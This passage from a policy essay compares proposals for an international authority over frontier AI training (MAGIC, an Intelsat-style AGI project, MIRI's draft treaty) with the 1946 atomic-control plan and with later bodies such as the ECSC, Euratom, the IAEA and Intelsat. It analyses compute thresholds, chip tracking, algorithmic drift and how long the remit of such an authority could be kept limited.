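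- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must report the run in advance, hand over the code, give inspectors access to the data, and use only approved methods;
- above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal;
- further training of a model that already exists is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

The ban therefore starts at a thousandth of Forethought's limit. That threshold is slightly below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

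An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the scheme by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, inspect data centres and update the rules day to day, though either country could veto its decisions. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each training run in the middle range, in writing and on the spot. The Technical Body's director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. If the director cut the upper limit to 10²³ FLOP after a scientific breakthrough and the United States disagreed, the limit would return to 10²⁴ a month later.

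Other members would accept the same duties but would have no vote on the Council unless the United States and China agreed to add them. The Council could invite them to its discussions and share secret information with them.

To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to find every linked group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, and put it in a declared facility. With fast, low-precision arithmetic, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training used half of that capacity, 16 of them would manage:

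16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

At that rate, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily, but breaking the ban would take much longer.

Companies and governments would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they were, with inspectors inside, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a monitored centre and use them remotely. People could go on using existing models, and developers could still make AI for specific jobs such as medical diagnosis. The Technical Body could even permit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for safety tests, self-driving cars or medicine. The treaty would also restrict research that made general AI more capable or cheaper to train.

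Data centres present the same difficulty as the reactors of 1946, because one that runs lawful models can also train illegal ones. The consultants proposed international ownership. Scher and colleagues rely instead on inspectors, cameras, power measurements and limits on the speed of the links between chips. The speed limits are meant to prevent training, which with current methods needs much faster links than running a finished model. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

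The draft presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence, so inspectors need not prove intent. The 1946 plan treated unauthorised uranium mines the same way. MIRI says that if inspectors found such a project, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, a targeted cyber or military attack.

### Who would own, license and inspect what

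| Plan | The body owns or runs | It licenses | Inspectors or governments check | Illegal | Left to states and companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The only advanced AI laboratory | Nothing outside the laboratory | Cloud training runs and chip supplies | All other training above the threshold | Narrow AI, smaller models, enforcing the ban |
| Intelsat for AGI | The models its contractors build | Outside training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP | Whether licensed models can automate AI research | Unlicensed runs above 10²⁷ FLOP | Smaller models and most uses of AI |
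| MIRI's draft agreement | No models or chips | Runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, a few larger ones, and chip transfers | Data centres, chip factories and researchers | Other runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | Owning chips, running existing models, AI for specific jobs |

MIRI's agency would own the least but would have the most to inspect, since it would have to track chips from manufacture to disposal, including chips never used for dangerous training. MAGIC would own more, but its monopoly would need much of the same inspection, because owning a laboratory would not reveal a secret rival in someone else's data centre. Ownership was more likely to help the Atomic Development Authority detect rivals, because it would have controlled the uranium they needed.

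Several plans combine these powers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes national regulation, an international agency to assess models and national regulators, and an agreement that lets countries buy the best chips only if they accept oversight. The United States and its allies would also run a public-private project, which would begin with a pilot and later absorb other projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, sorts AI by risk. States would allow very high-risk systems only in an international joint laboratory and ban extreme-risk systems even there.

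A 2026 proposal, *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, builds on MAGIC but treats the consortium's own power as a much greater danger. An international organisation would hold most of the world's advanced computing power in a few secure facilities and coordinate development there. States would keep their own means of stopping it, from collective off-switches to intervention by a single country in extreme cases.

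This plan would also control the use of AI as well as its training, by stopping anyone from building or running sufficiently powerful systems outside the monitored one. Its author argues that this is necessary because even if every state had equally capable AI, each would feel pressure to automate its economy and armed forces faster than its rivals. A government that wanted to use such a system to run its railways would need access to the organisation's computers, so the organisation's remit would reach into ordinary administration.

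### The objection to an exempt builder

Hausenloy and colleagues want a worldwide moratorium because nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe. Critics reply that, if so, the consortium doesn't know either. An AI that escaped human control would be just as dangerous if an international laboratory had built it, and physical security would not help much against a danger from the model itself. Scher and colleagues make the same point about regulators and international standards bodies, which have no special method for aligning AI with human values.

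The level of the threshold makes the consortium's exemption look even stranger. Governments will ask why they may not cross it for their own important projects if it is low enough to cross safely, but if it is so high that crossing it might be fatal, the consortium should not cross it either.

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and redesign them so that researchers can understand them and set limits on what they do. MAGIC would slowly build more capable systems only after it had made "provably safe" ones at existing levels of ability. If it could not prove its systems were safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

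Some dangers also depend on who builds AGI. A company that fears its competitors may skip tests, and one with poor security may have its model stolen. A monopoly could avoid the competitive pressure and reduce the risk of theft. Forethought thinks that a project well ahead of everyone else could slow down at critical moments, and that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable.

These are good reasons to prefer one careful builder to several competing ones, but they do not show that it would succeed. MAGIC's promise to stop is the stronger reply, and its value depends on how strictly the consortium keeps it. No one can yet prove that a large modern model is safe. If MAGIC demanded proof, it might spend many years doing only safety research while a ban stayed in place, but the critics' objection would still fully apply if it settled for encouraging test results.

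The objection applies more strongly to Forethought's project, which would pay for much larger training runs and eventually build superintelligence. Under its draft treaty, a model counts as safe if developers have tested it extensively to minimise the risk of losing control, which is a much lower standard than proof. Governments would set the rules for moving to more capable systems by a two-thirds vote, so they could also vote to relax them.

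The MAGIC proposal also does not specify who decides when the evidence is good enough. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the same decision for a treaty that caps training and later relaxes the cap. AI companies would work hard to formally meet any condition for relaxing it, whether or not the risk had fallen, and other interests might try to keep the cap after it had stopped being useful. Earlier treaties offer little guidance. None of the agreements Finke reviewed, which covered nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, specified criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

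Finke recommends a fixed period of restrictions. States would set up a new organisation at the start, and at the end of the period the organisation would specify the conditions for developing AI safely. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty started to catch up. The notice period in MIRI's draft is twelve months, during which the other members could make sure that the departing state would be unable to build superintelligence.

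If MAGIC adopted something like Finke's scheme, the people who wanted to build the next model would not also decide whether it was safe to build. That would be an improvement, though the new organisation would be powerful. Finke notes that governments might judge the risks differently from a council of experts, and might refuse to join if the council could overrule them.

Although Scher and colleagues support the ban, they suggest that governments might lift their restrictions after alignment researchers had years of success and experts agreed that their methods worked. Another possible condition is a globally monitored development project that proceeds "with due caution". Their proposal differs from MAGIC mainly over whether to create the institution that builds AGI before or after this evidence of safety exists. Creating it first would let its researchers help find the evidence, but its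 purpose would already be to build AGI. Members of Forethought's proposed consortium would have paid for enormous training runs and would expect a return on their shares, so they would have a financial reason to accept weaker evidence.

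## Can a boundary be drawn around one technology and kept there?

An authority limited to one technology needs a boundary that inspectors can recognise and that stays roughly where the founders drew it. Barnard and colleagues, the consultants of 1946, believed that atomic energy met both conditions. They called one chapter "The Problem Has Definable Boundaries", and wrote that protection would be vastly more difficult if people could soon get atomic energy from "clay or iron". A high official had reportedly predicted that people would soon get it from clay.

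### Why uranium looked like an edge

Their argument came from nuclear physics. Nuclei release energy on a large scale only when very light ones join (fusion) or very heavy ones split (fission). Iron is no use for either, because its nuclei are among the most tightly bound.

Fusion powers the sun, where the temperature is many millions of degrees and gravity holds the hot matter together. The consultants saw no way to sustain such a reaction on earth in the foreseeable future, and thought that "we may very well never learn to do so". That left fission, the splitting of nuclei. Physicists knew of perhaps a dozen kinds of nucleus that would split, but a bomb or a reactor needs a chain reaction, in which each split releases neutrons that split more nuclei. Uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain one. Plutonium can too, but it has to be made from uranium. An authority that controlled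 uranium would therefore control every route to a bomb. The plan also covered thorium, in case some uranium escaped the authority's control.

Both metals had few commercial uses in 1946, so an international monopoly would have disturbed little existing industry.

The consultants claimed less for this boundary than their chapter title suggests. They wanted arrangements with a reasonable prospect of lasting "for the next decade or two". They thought that if another material turned out to work, states could add it to a functioning system far more easily than they could set up the original system.

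### How the forecasts fared

The forecast about fusion failed first. In November 1952, less than seven years after the consultants reported, the United States exploded a fusion device. Much of its energy came from heavy hydrogen, which occurs in ordinary water and so is about as common as clay. The consultants had written about sustaining a reaction, as the sun does, but a bomb needs one only for an instant. They may also have known more than they wrote, since scientists at Los Alamos had studied a fusion bomb during the war, and Barnard and colleagues warned that secrecy kept some facts out of their report.

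Control of uranium would still have covered the hydrogen bomb. As far as anyone outside the weapons programmes knows, every hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion, and so contains uranium or plutonium. In 2022 scientists in California used lasers to set off a fusion reaction that released more energy than the lasers delivered, but the fuel was a tiny pellet and the lasers filled a building the size of a stadium. A weapon that needed no fission trigger would fall outside the 1946 boundary, but there is no public sign that anyone has built one.

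The claim about uranium itself has held up for eighty years. Physicists could in principle use a particle accelerator to turn thorium into bomb material without uranium, but the plan covered thorium anyway.

The boundary became harder for an inspector to see. The huge diffusion plants of 1946 gave way to gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed and need roughly a fiftieth of the electricity for the same amount of enrichment. A plant that could supply bombs now fits in an ordinary industrial building, or inside a mountain, as at Fordow in Iran, which Scher and colleagues mention as a target of American air strikes in June 2025. Ore also proved more abundant than the consultants expected. The Authority could have kept its remit to two elements, but it would have had to search many more places for much smaller signs, making its inspections far more intrusive.

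### Who moves the line

The consultants also divided activities within the field into dangerous and safe, and expected discoveries to shift the line. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggested that the charter define the clear cases of each, with some procedure for the doubtful ones.

That procedure would soon have been needed. The consultants classed uranium enrichment "by any methods now known to us" as dangerous. In the 1970s physicists began to separate uranium isotopes with finely tuned lasers, which did not exist in 1946. Someone would have had to decide whether the Authority's monopoly now covered laser laboratories, even though chemists and doctors used similar lasers for different work.

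The consultants had not settled who would make such decisions. If individual states had to approve, the country with the best lasers could have kept them outside the boundary. If the Security Council decided, any permanent member could have done the same with its veto. If the Authority decided alone, it would have set the limits of its own power. The negotiations ended before anyone had to choose.

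### Chips as the uranium of AI

The nearest thing to uranium in AI is the advanced chip, and the nearest thing to a reactor is the large data centre.

| | Uranium, as the consultants saw it in 1946 | AI chips in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Rich ores in few places, and no natural substitute | Factories make more every year, and other chips can do the same work more slowly |
| Visibility | Mines and very large plants | Large data centres are easy to find, small clusters are not |
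| Suppliers | A few ore-bearing regions | One dominant designer, one dominant manufacturer |
| Civilian use | Slight | Very wide |
| Dangerous product | Bomb material, which is hard to make and which a bomb uses up | Model weights, which anyone who has them can copy |

The strongest argument for controlling chips is that they have few suppliers. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the supply of the specialised memory. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also worked on the draft agreement, thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold are to find. Barnett doubts that a simpler way of making chips will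 appear soon, because new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

But this concentration depends on economics. A country can't create uranium ore, but with enough money, engineers and time it can build a chip industry. China already produces some notable AI chips of its own.

Chips are also becoming less rare. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. An element needs no special definition, but Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from others, so in their draft they measure how much computing a cluster can do, whatever its makers designed it for.

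The largest known data centre, in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and nobody could hide it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Those smaller clusters can still do a great deal. If each chip manages about 10¹⁵ operations a second, as in the earlier calculation for 16 of them, a cluster of 1,000 would reach the draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in:

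10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds, or just under 12 days

A cluster of 100 would take about four months. A government could therefore break the ban at a site its rivals might well miss.

The comparison between nuclear material and AI is weakest for the product, which in AI is a trained model's weights. Stolen plutonium is missing from its owner's stores and can make only a limited number of bombs. The weights of the leading openly available models take up around a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and copying them leaves the original intact. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Chips therefore work as a boundary only until someone trains a dangerous model, after which the authority would have to watch every cluster able to run it.

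### How fast a threshold drifts

Uranium-235 is no easier to split now than it was in 1946. A compute threshold has no such fixed point, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. If the amount of computing needed falls by a factor *r* each year, a threshold T must fall after *n* years to:

T ÷ rⁿ

Scher and colleagues assume that *r* is 3. To catch the same model after five years, their ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to:

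10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵ = 10²⁴ ÷ 243 ≈ 4 × 10²¹

That is below 10²², the level under which the draft lets anyone train a model without telling the authority. A developer could then match a model that was forbidden five years earlier without breaking any rule, unless someone had lowered both limits.

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study, and most newer estimates are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on one scale of ability, and its main method yields about 6. In one check on that result, the researchers took the first model to reach a given level and looked for later ones that matched it with less computing. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a similar comparison and gets the figure in its title, which means that the computing needed halves every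 two months. The best current estimate is probably the one in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article of February 2026 in which Anson Ho compares the earlier studies. His best guess is 10, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. At a factor of 10, the threshold after five years would be:

10²⁴ ÷ 10⁵ = 10¹⁹

The table applies his range to the 16 H100s that the draft would let anyone keep without monitoring. In 2025, those chips would have needed two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

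| Yearly fall in the computing needed | What 10²⁴ becomes after five years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 × 10²² | 23 days |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²¹ | 3 days |
| 10-fold | 10¹⁹ | 10 minutes |
| 50-fold | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 0.2 seconds |

The last row is absurd, since a fifth of a second of work should not be expected to reproduce a strong 2025 model. A rate that high could not last five years, and even the ten-minute figure is hard to believe. Ho finds the same problem with past progress. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold yearly gain would make it about a million times more efficient, though the two designs are not that different.

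He suggests two explanations, and both matter for a treaty. One is better data, including distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. The estimates usually count only the small model's training, so the saving looks enormous. But distillation mainly helps people catch up with existing models. It would help much less in building a model more dangerous than any in the world, which is what a ban is meant to prevent.

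The other explanation is that some improvements raise efficiency more in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such improvements, the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If that pattern is general, a cap that stopped training runs from growing would also slow the drift.

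This is the best reason to think the boundary might hold longer than the table implies. The evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions extend to 10²³. Ho also notes that models kept improving in the year before he wrote without much growth in training. The threshold would fail even at the slower rate, which he calculates as 2.23-fold a year. A training run that needs 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 2 × 10²² five years later, which the 16 unmonitored chips could complete in 13 days.

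### From data centres to ordinary computers

An authority could respond by lowering its limits each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and, with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. At the same rate, the draft's limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three.

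Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. The 16 chips cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 per cent more computing each year, which compounds to about 7.3 times as much after five years. If that trend and the threefold gain both continued, the hardware for an equivalent two-year run would cost:

$500,000 ÷ (243 × 7.3) ≈ $280

An authority that kept lowering its threshold would end up inspecting home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

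The same thing happens if developers learn to train one model across many small clusters, each below the limit. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such training would produce. The second measure would involve the authority in everyone's communications.

The alternative is to slow the drift by restricting the research that causes it. Barnett thinks governments would probably have to do this to restrain AI for more than a few months.

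### What the draft agreement does about research

The draft of November 2025 restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways of training outside monitored facilities or of evading the thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips and their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons besides the steady yearly gain. The first is that progress sometimes jumps. The transformer alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold, so under a limit of 10²⁴, a system that had needed the full amount would almost at once have needed only 1.4 × 10²³. The second is that a very different approach to AI might need far less computing, and inspectors would then learn little from counting chips. The restrictions could therefore extend beyond today's methods, for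 example to brain-inspired AI or connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain.

A division of the agreement's technical body would sort the restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they must prevent. Member states could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Each would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalise violations and receive reports from people who accidentally made a forbidden discovery. To check compliance, the division could arrange for American and Chinese officials to interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. It could also monitor where some researchers worked.

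Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and they try to limit the damage. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. They also think few people would need watching, since they estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. The lower figure fits a ban on frontier work today. If the drift continued, more of the others would become able to do something dangerous.

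One precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it, unless officials released it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether this rule violates free speech. The AI restrictions would cover a much larger and more open field, in which companies and universities have published their methods for years.

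### Does this make the remit general?

There is a strong argument that an authority over AI would also have power over other fields. The 1946 plan defined its subject mainly by a material. Apart from research on atomic explosives, work that involved no uranium or thorium was outside the Authority's monopoly. The AI draft defines its subject by an outcome, the creation of superintelligence, so it covers any method that might produce one. Better ways of learning from data are useful in medicine, finance and engineering, and an authority that decides which of them people may study has some power over all these fields. It would also govern speech, since the draft covers teaching and publishing.

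In 1946, Barnard and his fellow consultants thought that attempts to confine the inquiring mind were bound to fail and that they produced "Gestapo, inquisitions, wars".

The authority could also redraw its own boundary. The technical body may change the definition of restricted research under the same rules that apply to changing the thresholds, including the American and Chinese vetoes and the director's emergency power. The two countries can amend the agreement by consensus. The other members can only make recommendations, though they would have to obey the new rule. This settles the question the consultants left open, but it gives the decision to two states.

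Even so, "general" overstates the body's powers. It would have no say over taxes, borders, ordinary crime or most science, and a government could still run its economy as it liked with existing AI. The body would not meet the definition of a world government, but its powers would lack a boundary that an outsider could check. Anyone can establish whether a mine produces uranium, but deciding whether a new training method "materially advances" towards superintelligence takes expert judgement, and the body would employ many of the experts.

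### A temporary or shrinking remit

Supporters can reply that the authority need not last. A brief authority can be narrower than a long one because drift takes time. Over six months, a threshold of 10²⁴ would have to fall only to about 6 × 10²³ at the threefold rate, or 3 × 10²³ at the tenfold rate. The founders could allow for that by starting with a lower limit, without restricting researchers. Over ten years at the threefold rate, the threshold would have to fall almost 60,000-fold.

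The people who most want the ban expect it to last a long time. Scher and colleagues think it may take decades to learn how to make superintelligence safe. Their draft requires a review conference every three years but has no expiry date.

The other reply is that the authority's remit could shrink as researchers learn more. The draft limits computing because nobody can yet predict a new model's abilities. If researchers learned to do so, the authority could ban dangerous models directly and stop restricting harmless ones. Better security built into chips would also help. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing it might take two to five years. Inspectors could then monitor chips remotely, and owners would no longer have to keep their chips in declared facilities. The technical body could also exempt more kinds of work as it came to understand them. The draft already allows such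 exemptions for self-driving cars and medical technology.

This is the better of the two replies, because it makes the authority's power depend on the ignorance that justifies it. But the draft makes restrictions easier to tighten than to loosen. The director can extend a restriction overnight in an emergency, while either the United States or China can veto any relaxation, even if everyone else thinks the danger has passed. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against pressure to weaken the rules.

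Leaks of forbidden discoveries would push the boundary outward. Barnett classes progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse. No authority could recover a published method the way the Atomic Development Authority could, in principle, have recovered stray uranium. Each leak would mean that inspectors had to look for smaller amounts of computing, so the remit would shrink only if safety research moved faster than the leaks.

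## Have limited international bodies stayed within their limits?

Since 1945, governments have created dozens of international bodies that each deal with a single field. A few had powers on paper similar to those the consultants of 1946 proposed. One could set production quotas for Europe's steelworks, and another still owns the plutonium in Europe's civil nuclear industry. The history of these bodies is the best available evidence on whether an organisation with a narrow remit keeps to it.

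### Functionalism and spillover

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist who worked in Britain, argued for single-purpose bodies in *A Working Peace System* (1943). His approach, functionalism, was to identify a practical need and then work out what powers would meet it. *International functionalism and democracy* describes the underlying view that institutions work best if their function determines the form and scope of their authority. Under Mitrany's plan, the countries of one continent might run their railways together while a worldwide body ran aviation, and the two bodies would not need the same members. He admired the Tennessee Valley Authority, which managed one river system across seven American states.

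No higher authority would govern these bodies. *David Mitrany on the international anarchy* (Ashworth, 2017) calls this "an order without an orderer". Advocates of a limited-purpose authority hope for something similar.

But Mitrany's principle does not set a permanent limit on an authority's powers. He disliked constitutions that divided up powers in advance, and expected the powers needed for each task to become clear from the work. An authority would therefore need more power if its task grew. The task of limiting AI training, for example, would grow once developers learned to train with fewer chips.

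Critics have also found him naive about politics. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?* objects that he trusted too much in common needs and implied that experts could settle political conflicts by debate. *International functionalism and democracy* replies that functionalism's basic logic does not favour experts over voters or require harmony, and that people without a strong shared identity might still commit to meeting shared needs democratically.

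The American political scientist Ernst Haas expected narrow bodies to lead to broad ones. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he studied the European Coal and Steel Community as a case of this. *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) sets out the steps in his theory. Once a European authority governed an industry, that industry's firms, unions and workers would benefit and come to see their fortunes as tied to the authority. Other industries would notice and ask for the same arrangement. Haas called this process "spillover", and it could also happen because fields overlap. For example, a common market in steel is hard to maintain if each country's railways charge foreign steelmakers more than local ones, so an authority over steel soon has a reason to want power over freight.

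Haas welcomed spillover. For someone who wants to keep an authority confined to one technology, it is a warning.

### The European Coal and Steel Community

Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed the European Coal and Steel Community in May 1950. The Allies were about to give up their control of German heavy industry, and Germany's neighbours feared that it would use its coal and steel to rearm or to hold back their recovery. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the fifty-year treaty in 1951.

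The treaty created a High Authority of nine members, who decided by majority vote. On paper it could:

- make firms publish their prices and charge all customers alike;
- ban cartels, and block mergers meant to dominate the market;
- help to pay for investments, or prohibit them;
- fine firms that broke the rules;
- set production quotas in a "manifest crisis".

Jean Monnet, who drafted the plan for the European Coal and Steel Community, had wanted its High Authority to be more independent. The Dutch insisted on a Council of Ministers to control it, and the Council had to approve the Authority's policy measures. A court heard disputes between firms, governments and the High Authority.

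Alter and Steinberg show that governments ignored much of this in practice. When they opened the common market in February 1953, they agreed to abolish tariffs and quotas that were not in force. The French government kept controlling domestic steel prices, which broke the treaty. West Germany delayed action against cartels until the effort to break up its big firms ended in 1958. Discriminatory rail rates survived as a hidden subsidy.

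The High Authority admitted in 1954 that firms broke its price rules more often than they kept them. It responded by letting firms charge up to 2.5 per cent above or below their published prices. French and Italian steelmakers sued, and the court struck the concession down. Alter and Steinberg find it ironic that the court really held only the High Authority to the rules.

The High Authority failed the first time it tried to use its main emergency power. When coal prices collapsed in 1959, it asked the member states to declare a manifest crisis. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg wanted its help, but West Germany, France and Italy refused. The governments agreed to a declaration only at the start of the 1980s, after years of overproduction had ruined the steel market and expensive national rescues had not worked. By then the European Commission had taken over the High Authority's job.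 It imposed quotas on about 80 per cent of steel products, but governments kept subsidising their own firms.

Alter and Steinberg think the treaty's expiry date made this easier, since governments could hand over extraordinary powers without fearing a permanent loss. This supports limiting an authority's duration, but it also means that states may give a temporary authority powers they would refuse a permanent one. Governments refused to use the powers when steel went into recession again in the early 1990s, and the powers lapsed when the Community expired on schedule in 2002.

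### How far spillover explains the European Union

Six years after signing the coal and steel treaty, the same six countries agreed to create the European Economic Community, which covered most of their economies and later became the European Union. On the surface, this is what Haas predicted.

In 1957 the coal and steel authority was struggling to enforce its own price rules, so the general community did not grow out of its success. Governments had also rejected a proposed transport community, which would have been the most obvious next step if overlapping problems were driving integration. And they gave the new community weaker powers. The High Authority could fine firms and withhold funds, but at first the new Commission could only sue a disobedient government for a judgment that carried no penalty. Alter and Steinberg conclude that governments wanted less supranational power than they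 had agreed to in 1951.

A weaker form of spillover is more plausible. The foreign ministers who relaunched European integration at Messina in 1955 had met to choose a new president for the High Authority, so the Community at least gave them a reason to meet. Its treaty was also a model for the general community's treaty, including the procedure by which national judges refer questions to the European court. In the general community, this procedure helped the court make European law binding inside each country. Governments had also learned that they could restrain a supranational body, which may have made them less afraid to create another.

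The founders' intentions explain more than any of this. Schuman presented coal and steel as a first step towards a European federation, and most of the plan's supporters hoped for one too. They chose a narrow field because it was a practical place to start. Oppenheimer had similar hopes for the Atomic Development Authority.

The Coal and Steel Community governed only coal, steel and closely related matters. European institutions got their broader powers from new treaties, which every member had to ratify. The Community therefore never exceeded its remit, but it was part of the reason its members later decided to create a general authority.

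### Euratom

In 1957 the six countries also founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, which still exists. It comes closer than any other body to the international ownership that the consultants proposed. Under its treaty, Euratom owns the plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233 in its members' civil industry. Only its Supply Agency may sign contracts for nuclear fuel. European inspectors check that nobody diverts the fuel, and for serious breaches the Commission can put a plant under administration for up to four months or take away its material.

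The next article of the treaty makes this ownership largely nominal by giving anyone who has properly obtained the material an unlimited right to use and consume it. A German power company can buy enriched uranium, store it and burn it in a reactor, though the fuel legally belongs to the Community throughout. Companies usually negotiate their own purchase contracts, and the Agency then signs them. Material for defence is exempt, so Euratom had no control over the French bomb programme, which tested its first bomb in 1960.

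France went further and argued in the 1960s that the rules on fuel supply had lapsed and it could therefore buy fuel without the Agency. The European Court of Justice ruled against France in 1971, but the Agency never became the central buyer the treaty describes. The Commission has rarely used its strongest sanction. In 1990, for instance, it put a fuel factory at Lingen in Germany under administration after the plant had exported some enriched uranium without noticing.

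Euratom shows that an international body can own bomb material for decades without gaining power over its members' economies. But Euratom neither runs nuclear plants nor decides where to build them, so its record is weak evidence against Gromyko's fear of foreign owners.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953 as a kind of bank. The nuclear powers would hand over uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles, and the agency would guard the material and supply it for peaceful use. The agency's statute, in force since 1957, lets the agency require some countries to deposit surplus plutonium with it so that they cannot build up a stock.

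The bank hardly came into being. The United States and the Soviet Union preferred to supply friendly countries directly and on their own terms, and the agency has not used its right to collect surplus plutonium. The agency's most visible reserve is a store of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, filled in 2019 as insurance for countries that lose their supplier. It holds roughly enough to fuel one large power reactor.

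The agency's inspection powers grew a great deal. In the 1960s its inspectors checked only plants or shipments that a government had placed under safeguards. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons had to declare all their nuclear material, but inspectors mostly visited agreed points at declared sites. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at Tuwaitha, a site the agency had regularly inspected.

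Some of the new powers came from interpreting existing agreements more broadly. The agency's board affirmed in 1992 that inspectors could ask to see undeclared sites, and the agency began to use intelligence from member states. It also swabbed surfaces for minute traces of enriched uranium. Other powers needed new law. Under the Additional Protocol, a model agreement of 1997, a state must report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges. Inspectors can visit many more places, often with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours'.

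The remit grew after a failure, whereas Haas had expected growth to follow success. Governments accepted closer inspection because Iraq had shown that the old system could miss a bomb programme. Each state still decides for itself whether to accept the protocol. About 140 had done so by 2025, but Brazil and Egypt had not. North Korea refused the agency's request to see two undeclared sites in 1993, expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

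The agency has also stayed within atomic energy. It helps hospitals provide radiotherapy and farmers control pests with sterilised insects, but promoting peaceful uses was part of its job from the start. Its new powers made it more intrusive only within that field.

### Intelsat

The original Intelsat, on which Forethought modelled its plan for AGI, began in 1964 under interim agreements. Member countries held ownership and votes in proportion to their investment. Comsat, an American company created by Congress, started with a 61 per cent share and also managed the system. The other members accepted this because only the United States could then build and launch the satellites, and because the agreements committed everyone to negotiating permanent terms.

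The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and reduced American control. They tied each country's share to its use of the network and capped any member's votes on the board at 40 per cent. Comsat's role as manager ended by 1979. The United States had agreed to give up part of its dominant position on a timetable, and it did so. But the stakes were lower than they would be with AGI, and the United States still had the world's largest space industry.

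Intelsat never had a complete legal monopoly, but its members had to consult it before setting up a rival international system, so that the new system would not cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". When ships needed satellite communications, governments created a separate organisation, Inmarsat, in 1979, much as Mitrany would have advised. In 1984 President Reagan decided that competing systems were in the American national interest. In 1988 a private company, PanAmSat, launched a rival satellite, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened.

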